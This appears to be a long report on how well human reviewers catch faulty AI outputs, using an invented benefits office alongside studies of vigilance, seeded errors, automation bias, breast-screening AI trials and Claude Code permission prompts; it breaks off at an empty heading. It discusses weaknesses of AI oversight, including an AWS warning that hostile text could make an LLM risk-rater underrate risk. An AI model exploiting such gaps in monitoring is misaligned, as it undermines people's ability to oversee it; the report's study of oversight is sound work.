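| Slow the AI system | Less than 24 reviewer hours for the day | Shift lead | A tested control on the drafting rate |
| Automated review | Outputs will pass their reply limits despite the earlier measures | Head of service, in writing | A measured detection rate and a list of letters it may release |
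| Stop | Nobody can review adequately, or the automated review fails a test | Anyone on duty can stop it; the head of service restarts it | A working off switch and a manual procedure for urgent cases |

A second site has its own queue. If it also has five reviewers who are busy 80% of the time, it can take about 40 extra letters a day, which is a third of the letters the first site flags. NRC inspectors look for a similar problem when they check that no one has conflicting emergency duties.

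Postponing the random sample frees 8 hours a day, but the office should do this for two days at most. If it is still short after that, it should draft fewer letters. Three people at work can review about 97 flagged letters, which corresponds to roughly 1,600 drafts rather than 2,000.

Automated review comes late in the order because a second AI system may make the same mistakes as the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* allows an agent with more authority to answer an escalated request, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can approve some actions automatically. AWS warns that when a language model rates a request's risk, hostile text in the material it reads could make it rate the risk as low. The office could let an automated reviewer hold any letter but release only the kinds that would do little harm if wrong.

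### Handover and the backlog

A deputy may not know what the absent reviewer knew. Research on hospital handovers gives some idea of how much this matters. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies covering more than a million operations. Patients whose anaesthetist handed over to another during surgery had a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications. But 13 of the studies used past records, and handovers are more likely in long operations, which are riskier anyway. Most studies adjusted for this, though perhaps not completely. The one randomised trial, with 1,772 patients, found no increase in harm.

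*Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* also found no significant link between handovers and deaths in hospital among about 21,000 patients. A new person may even help. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* cites a study of intensive care in which mortality was lower when a different doctor covered the night. These studies don't show that handing over AI review is safe, but the randomised trial is a good reason not to leave a post empty just because a deputy would have to take over partway through.

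A structured handover probably helps. In *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, a study on children's wards, 7% of handovers had errors with a structured electronic form, compared with 18% before. Writing the report also took less than half as long. The two groups came from different periods, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. In the benefits office, the form could list half-finished letters, unanswered questions to caseworkers and any new kind of fault reviewers have noticed.

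If nobody reviews for a whole day, 120 flagged letters and 40 sampled ones will be waiting the next morning. Five people reviewing all day would need four days to catch up. If they take letters in order of arrival, new letters will be late throughout that time. They should start with the ones closest to their reply limits, and keep spending 12 minutes on each.

Some of the waiting letters will be out of date. *Agent-First Tool API* resumes an approved action from a saved copy, so the system does exactly what the reviewer approved. But an applicant may have found a job since the system drafted the letter. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, checks an approved action again under its current rules and information before running it, and waiting requests can expire. The office could similarly check each file for changes before a reviewer spends time on the letter.

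### Unannounced drills

The office won't know whether its cover works until it runs a test without announcing the time. The NRC's *Emergency Response Organization On-Shift Staffing and Augmentation Drills* (2011), a procedure for new nuclear plants, requires the plant to keep the drill time confidential. Staff may know a drill is coming, and the message tells them it isn't a real emergency, but they have to respond as if it were. Inspectors wait at the emergency facilities to see whether people arrive in time.

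*KAG 001 Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024), from South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, describes two drills held outside working hours. In one, standby staff have 15 minutes to phone in, and everyone must be reachable within 35. In the other, called "touch-the-wall", they have to travel to their posts, which can reveal problems that a phone call would miss. The equivalent for AI review is to have the deputy log in and decide on a real or seeded output, which would show whether their password had expired.

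The benefits office might take its regular reviewers off the queue one Friday afternoon and add a faulty letter to a fictional applicant, with a one-hour reply limit. It would record when the deputy responded, whether the deputy found the fault, and whether the right default took effect if nobody replied. Another drill could switch off the review tool or the usual contact method. NRC inspectors also ask about the backup call-out system, and if a plant has never tested it, they may interview staff to check who knows how to use it.

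Twelve successful monthly drills would show only, with 95% confidence, that cover fails less than 22% of the time. Drills are more useful for finding specific faults, so the office should repeat a failed drill once it has fixed the cause.

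## Experiments on how accurately people review

The calculations for the invented office assume that reviewers notice 80% of the faulty letters they are given. That number is a guess, and experiments have found much lower rates, even for faults that look obvious afterwards.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of approval before release. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to replace most of these prompts with an automated classifier. It published the result when it announced that the classifier was now the default.

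A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

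The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The classifier's rate didn't change as sessions got longer.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. People stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

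Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It also does not say who chose the dangerous commands or how the vendor decided when to show them. The timing matters because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The people who saw theirs after 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. If so, the fall from 17% to 5% is partly due to differences between people.

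With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But the testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers protecting real projects might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If the benefits office's reviewers performed this poorly, they would stop about 4 of the 28 faulty letters flagged each day. A 12-minute review would be worthwhile only for letters with more than a 29% chance of a fault, and the average flagged letter has a 23% chance. But the office shouldn't use the 13.6% figure either, because carefully reviewing a file is a different task from answering a prompt.

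### Rare faults are easier to miss

Each tester encountered one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

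Improving an AI system's accuracy can therefore make its reviewers less accurate. Suppose the share of faulty outputs falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss faults at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. The share of outputs that are faulty and get past review then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. That is about a fivefold reduction, but it would be tenfold if reviewers still missed the same share of faults.

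The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

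The effect persisted even though the mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection software. The comparison doesn't isolate prevalence, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real.

A reviewer can miss more faults for two reasons. One is that they get worse at telling faulty from sound. The other is that they demand stronger evidence before calling something faulty. Signal detection theory separates these into sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

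d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with a higher c is more cautious and reports fewer faults, real or imagined.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which may mean that journals favored striking results.

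In the mammogram study, false alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. By the formulas above, c was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more cautious about calling a mammogram abnormal at work. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79, so something other than caution, perhaps interruptions, may have contributed. The difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance, however.

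Some of this caution is reasonable. A reviewer who wants to do the least total harm should report a fault if the evidence is more than

(1 − p)/p × A/M

times as likely to come from a faulty letter as from a sound one, where p is the share of letters that are faulty, A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed fault. In the office, (1 − p)/p is about 3.3 for flagged letters and 156 for unflagged ones. Whatever the costs, the reviewer should demand about 47 times stronger evidence for a letter from the random sample.

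The office uses the sample to measure the fault rate, so this caution makes the rate look too low. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of faults in flagged letters but only 60% in sampled ones. If the true fault rate were 0.64%, an office that used the 80% figure to correct its sample for missed faults would estimate 0.48%.

People are also more likely to miss a fault if it is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So reviewers who often find wrong sums in flagged letters might still overlook a wrongful repayment demand, which they may see once a year.

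### Long sessions

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect signals the longer they keep watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A benefits letter also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention drifts can reread the paragraph, provided they notice the lapse.

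Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and examined how often their minds wandered. They concluded that people missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. This differs from the explanation based on caution, but both could apply to the same reviewer.

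In Anthropic's test, the lower detection rate after 50 prompts could be a vigilance decrement, or testers could have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another. A break might cure tiredness, but the tester would come back with the same expectation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying session length and the number of dangerous commands independently.

According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. An office that adopted the same limit would be doing so as a precaution, with little evidence that 20 minutes is the right length.

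### Accepting the machine's suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow wrong advice.

In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of extra effort suggests that review software should make rejecting a letter as easy as approving it. If approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form, some reviewers will probably approve letters they have doubts about.

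A reviewer who approves a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake alone, so a high approval rate doesn't prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure. The person first decides without help, then sees the AI's answer and decides again. Researchers count how often a wrong AI answer makes someone abandon a right one. The benefits office could do this with past cases by asking a reviewer to work out the award before showing them a faulty draft.

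The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on it more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

### Seeded errors at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years to measure whether screeners are paying attention. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback, and the system records the share of inserted threats they find. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

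At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the planted fake threats. That rate applies to real threats only if they are equally hard to find, so a good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee that screeners catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but that figure comes from a different test and can't be compared directly with the 88%.

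Reviewers can also learn to recognise seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's false-threat images. After adjusting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when the threat was in a bag. A screener who looks for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

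The mammogram study avoided this by using real cases. It replaced the names and numbers with fictitious ones, kept the year of birth, and added suitable histories and records. An office could similarly reuse old letters with their complete files. Faults that were found on appeal would make better seeds than faults that reviewers caught, because the latter include only faults that reviewers can catch. The software must also keep seeded letters from reaching applicants, even if a reviewer approves them.

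#### How many seeds, and in which queue

If a reviewer detects 80% of the seeds, the earlier formula for estimating a rate gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 25 seeds and 8 with 100. Airport data also suggest that about 100 false threats per screener give a reliable measure, provided the threats are sufficiently hard to spot.

Suppose each of the office's five reviewers gets one seeded letter a day among the flagged ones. Together, these letters take an hour of reviewer time a day. The team reviews 100 seeded letters in four weeks, but an individual needs 20 weeks to review that many. The office can therefore check the team's detection rate every month, but should be slow to judge one reviewer on a few misses.

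Seeds also make faults more common, which changes the behaviour they are meant to measure. Five seeds a day raise the share of faulty letters in the flagged queue from 23% to 26%, which should hardly matter. In the random sample of 40 unflagged letters, one seed a day raises the share from 0.64% to about 3%, and reviewers may become more alert than they would be without seeds. One seed a week would raise it to 1.1%, but collecting 100 seeds would take nearly two years. The cases that Evans and colleagues inserted also raised the prevalence of cancer, from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they thought was too small to matter.

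An office that always keeps seeds in the queue has less of a problem, because it measures the rate under its reviewers' normal working conditions. If it seeded the queue for only one month, it would be wrong to assume that the rate held for the rest of the year.

### Which remedies work

Seeds can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T or O among similar shapes, with each target present in 10% of the displays. They then mixed in extra displays with known targets. In one experiment, 80% of the extra displays contained one of the letters, and detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Detection of a letter did not improve at all when the extra displays never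 contained it.

A queue seeded only with wrong sums might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong sums but no better at noticing that a letter is based on a misreading of the applicant's circumstances. Seeds also made up a quarter of all displays in the experiment. To match that proportion, the office would have to add 53 letters to its 160 reviews a day, which would take more than ten hours. Adding only five letters a day is unlikely to produce the same gain.

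| Remedy | Result in experiments |
|---|---|
| Seeds spread through the work, with feedback | Becker and colleagues found better detection of targets like the seeds |
| A short burst of common targets, with feedback | Better detection, with more false alarms in one set of tests |
| Feedback after every item | Caruso and colleagues found greater caution about rare targets |
| Two people searching | Mixed results |
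| A forced delay before answering | The prevalence effect remained |
| Recording people on video | Better detection overall, but the prevalence effect remained |
| Showing half the display at a time | The prevalence effect remained |

Feedback appears to help in one row and do harm in another. When faults are rare, telling reviewers after every letter whether they were right teaches them to expect no faults, because most letters have none. Feedback on a missed seed has the opposite effect, because it reminds them that faults exist. In some experiments on blood cells and road hazards that Caruso and colleagues cite, the prevalence effect disappeared when people got no feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for reviewers who seldom learn what they missed.

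*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading feedback also helps, but Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated reports of misses made people raise too many alarms. An employer that lied to reviewers about their mistakes would also struggle to get them to believe its real measurements.

Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking office reviewers to name the most doubtful sentence in each letter might make them read more closely, but they would still have to decide whether to stop the letter.

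Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of review, so the mixed results are disappointing. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so an office that already has two people read its riskiest letters shouldn't replace one of them with test cases.

The case for breaks, smaller batches and rotation between tasks is more indirect. They should help if detection falls because people get tired or their minds wander, and they waste little time if the office has other work for reviewers. Anthropic's figures suggest that long runs of prompts are risky, but the company did not test whether a pause restores detection. An office could test this by comparing detection rates for seeded letters read early and late in a shift, before and after it introduces breaks.

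Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer should reduce automation bias. Researchers have tested reading order in a trial with mammogram readers. But this method requires the reviewer to do the whole job, so the office would probably reserve it for its riskiest letters.

### From the laboratory to expert reviewers

Many experiments use tasks far removed from professional review. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft, and received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst. This is a good way to vary time pressure and the accuracy of advice separately. But a benefits reviewer has 12 minutes and a file to consult, and may have to work out that two documents contradict each other. Someone who is good at one of these tasks can be poor at the other.

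Motivation also differs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. The studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Estimates of automation bias from crowd workers are therefore probably too high for experienced caseworkers.

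Expertise seems to offer less protection against the prevalence effect. Besides the radiologists, people who had just completed professional training also showed the effect in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). However, most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few went below 1%, the range that includes the office's unflagged letters. The experiments also tested visual search, so the same numbers may not apply to reading and reasoning.

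A session of an hour or two also can't show what happens over months, as reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right or lose practice at deciding cases themselves. Seeded cases in everyday work could track such changes, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method routinely to check quality. A benefits office could probably set it up more easily, because its letters and files are already in its own software.

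## Trials in breast screening

Breast screening shows how well people review very large numbers of real cases. Radiologists in programmes such as Germany's read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the large Swedish and English trials, screening found cancer in 5 to 9 of every 1,000 women, so cancers are about as rare as faults among the invented office's unflagged letters. In much of Europe, two people read every scan, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements.

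Screening programmes also learn what their readers missed when a cancer comes to light after a clear scan and before the next screening. These interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Not all of them are mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. The other 82 showed no visible signs, just as some SNAP errors leave no trace in the case file.

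The second reader finds a few extra cancers but takes a lot of time to do so. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours of work if a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

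### Reading order and fatigue

If readers miss more cancers as a session goes on, two readers who take the same scans in the same order will both be most likely to miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy, having the second reader go through the batch backwards. The trial ran for a year at 46 English screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

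Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which makes a gain that large unlikely. In 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

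The remedy probably failed because individual readers were already about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th scan of a batch as in the first. However, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th scan.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for fatigue to show. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to study longer sessions, and counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Readers' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, did not fall over 200 scans read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. They also sped up from 74 seconds a scan to 55 and raised fewer false alarms.

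These readers had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and regularly audit their own results. They also chose when to take breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired. The data therefore don't show how readers would perform if they had to clear a queue by the end of the day. The researchers did not record working hours or how tired readers felt.

A Norwegian study that they cite is less reassuring. Over the first 100 scans of a session, readers found 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. One possible explanation is that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women as they went on. Becoming stricter mostly removes false alarms if readers start out recalling women on slight evidence, but it makes them miss more cancers if they are already strict. A benefits office whose reviewers stop letters only when nearly certain should therefore worry more about long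 sessions than the English results suggest.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether most scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe how the trial worked in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

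In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to give a score, the scan went to two radiologists as usual. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the scan before turning on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. They were also told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the AI had raised an obvious false alarm.

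Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
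| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

#### The workload calculation

The reading counts include consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case. In the AI arm, every scan had one reading, the 3,800 high-risk scans and the 368 without a score had a second, and there were 2,023 meetings:

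53,043 + 3,800 + 368 + 2 × 2,023 = 61,257

With double reading, there were two readings per scan and 1,958 meetings:

2 × 52,872 + 2 × 1,958 = 109,660

Both totals are within 32 readings of the published counts. From those counts, the reduction is 1 − 61,248/109,692, or 44.2%.

The trial measured the reduction in readings but not the time saved. At 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings saved would come to about 970 hours. The real saving was probably smaller, because the second readings cut were mostly of scans that looked harmless and were likely to be quick to read. In the English data, half the scans took no more than 36 seconds but the average was 69 seconds, so slow scans took up much of the reading time.

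#### How good the trigger was

Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI arm were in scans that Transpara scored 10. That is 85% of detected cancers in 7% of the scans, compared with 70% of faults in 6% of letters for the invented office's triggers. But the 85% excludes cancers that nobody noticed. In earlier studies of the same software, only about 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

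Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%, although they were instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This is good evidence that they were willing to overrule a warning. It doesn't show whether a low score made them careless, and Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time.

### Non-inferior does not mean better

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to many more interval cancers than double reading. It accepted in advance an increase of up to 20%, given the reading time saved. The AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, the AI arm was non-inferior.

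The same confidence interval includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to 82 cancers against 93, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Even so, The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* claims a reduction in its title, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports the 12% as an achievement. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), however, quotes the trial's lead author as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

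Whether 20% was a reasonable limit is a value judgement. In a programme that screens a million women, that limit would allow about 350 extra interval cancers.

The trial did show superiority in the number of cancers found at screening. The AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. That fall should have been much larger if all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of them would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding cancers early can save lives, but it also leads to needless treatment when the cancer would never have done harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. That suggests a real benefit, but later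 screening rounds will provide better evidence.

The mismatch also makes the two sensitivity figures harder to compare. A cancer that both radiologists missed in the double-reading arm lowers that arm's sensitivity only if it was diagnosed during follow-up.

### What MASAI does not isolate

The AI arm changed several things at once. Fewer scans had a second reading, and radiologists saw risk scores, marks on suspicious areas and a special instruction for the riskiest scans. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, so a programme that dropped the second reader but did not show the marks might find fewer cancers than before.

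The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would demand more evidence before recalling a low-risk woman and less before recalling a high-risk one. This design uses the prevalence effect, but it also means that MASAI provides little evidence about triggers that reviewers can't see.

In MASAI, two readers checked each scan in the comparison arm, and at least one still read every scan in the AI arm. The trial therefore supports giving most outputs one review instead of two, but not sending unflagged letters out unread, as the invented office does. All the readers worked in one Swedish department, with one AI system and one make of scanner.

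### Scans that nobody reads

If radiologists had not read the scans that the AI scored 1 to 7, the reading workload in MASAI would have fallen by about 81% instead of 44%. Those scans came from 30,464 of the first 39,996 women in the AI arm, and radiologists found six cancers among them. At 50 scans an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer, more than twice the 45 hours per extra cancer under ordinary double reading.

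Six is a minimum, however, because radiologists who knew that a scan had a low score may have looked less carefully. Radiologists also recall women who report symptoms such as a lump. These cases made up about a quarter of recalls (114 of 440) among women whose scans had a single reading. A programme that leaves scans unread would need another way to follow up reported symptoms.

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach with 31,301 women. Its AI strategy treated low-risk scans as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that about two-thirds of scans were in the unread group. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard double reading, and detection rose from 6.3 to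 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

Recalls rose by 14.8%, though, and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. The increases in detection and recalls both occurred in ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both stayed about the same.

Leaving scans unread can't itself have found more cancers. The gain must have come from the remaining third, which radiologists read with AI support, and it may hide some cancers missed among the unread scans. AITIC could detect some of those misses because every scan went through both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells the software. Two radiologists therefore read even the low-risk scans under the standard procedure, and no woman depended on the AI alone. The trial's main outcomes were workload, detection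 and recalls, none of which includes cancers that both strategies missed.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also kept two human readers for every scan while estimating how screening would do with fewer. One reader plus AI found 261 cancers, against 250 for two readers, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone also did about as well as two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged them, so the AI alone did not decide whom to recall.

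*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, which used AI only to add reviews. Two people read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman for whom the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her scan with the suspicious areas marked.

| Study | Human readers for the lowest-risk scans | Main safeguard against an AI miss |
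|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One | A radiologist read every scan, and the trial could have stopped if detection fell to 3 per 1,000 |
| AITIC | None in the AI strategy, two in the parallel standard reading | Standard double reading of every scan |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two | AI could send extra scans to a meeting but could not remove any from review |
| GEMINI | Two | AI could only prompt an extra review |

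None of these studies shows what happens when a programme relies on the AI and stops the parallel readings. Such a programme would lose the safeguard that made AITIC safe to run, and checking a random sample of scans could hardly replace it. At MASAI's rate of six cancers in 30,464 low-risk scans, radiologists would have to read about 15,000 low-risk scans for a 95% chance of including at least one cancer. Interval cancers are a better check, but they can take two years to appear.

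By then the AI may have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The newer version did no better on interval cancers. The scans can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold. A programme that leaves low-risk scans unread should therefore track the share of scans that get low scores every week, and return low-risk scans to human readers if that share changes suddenly.

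## Records of review in software work

Software teams keep fuller records of review than cancer screening programmes do, because their tools log every approval. But the logs seldom show whether an approval was right, whereas screening programmes eventually learn of many of the cancers their readers missed.

The records cover two kinds of approval before release. A coding agent can ask its user for permission before each action, such as running a command. Later, a developer submits the finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before it is added to the shared code.

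### One prompt at a time

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's announcement in August put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many people click without reading.

Users may well be refusing the bad requests, but the approval rate can't show whether they are. It would be 97% if 3% of requests were bad and users refused exactly those, but also if 20% were bad and users caught only 15% of them.

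Bad requests are probably rare, which makes the approval rate even less informative. If one request in 200 is bad, a user who catches every bad one approves 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than a user who approves everything unread. Real users refuse more than 0.5%, presumably because they also turn down harmless commands that aren't what they wanted.

The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed better commands. Users also decide which prompts they see, and the approval rate leaves out everything that runs without one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

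Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which Anthropic contrasts with 3% of single actions. People probably read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Measuring attention requires requests with known right answers, so Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is more informative than its usage records.

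### What experienced users do

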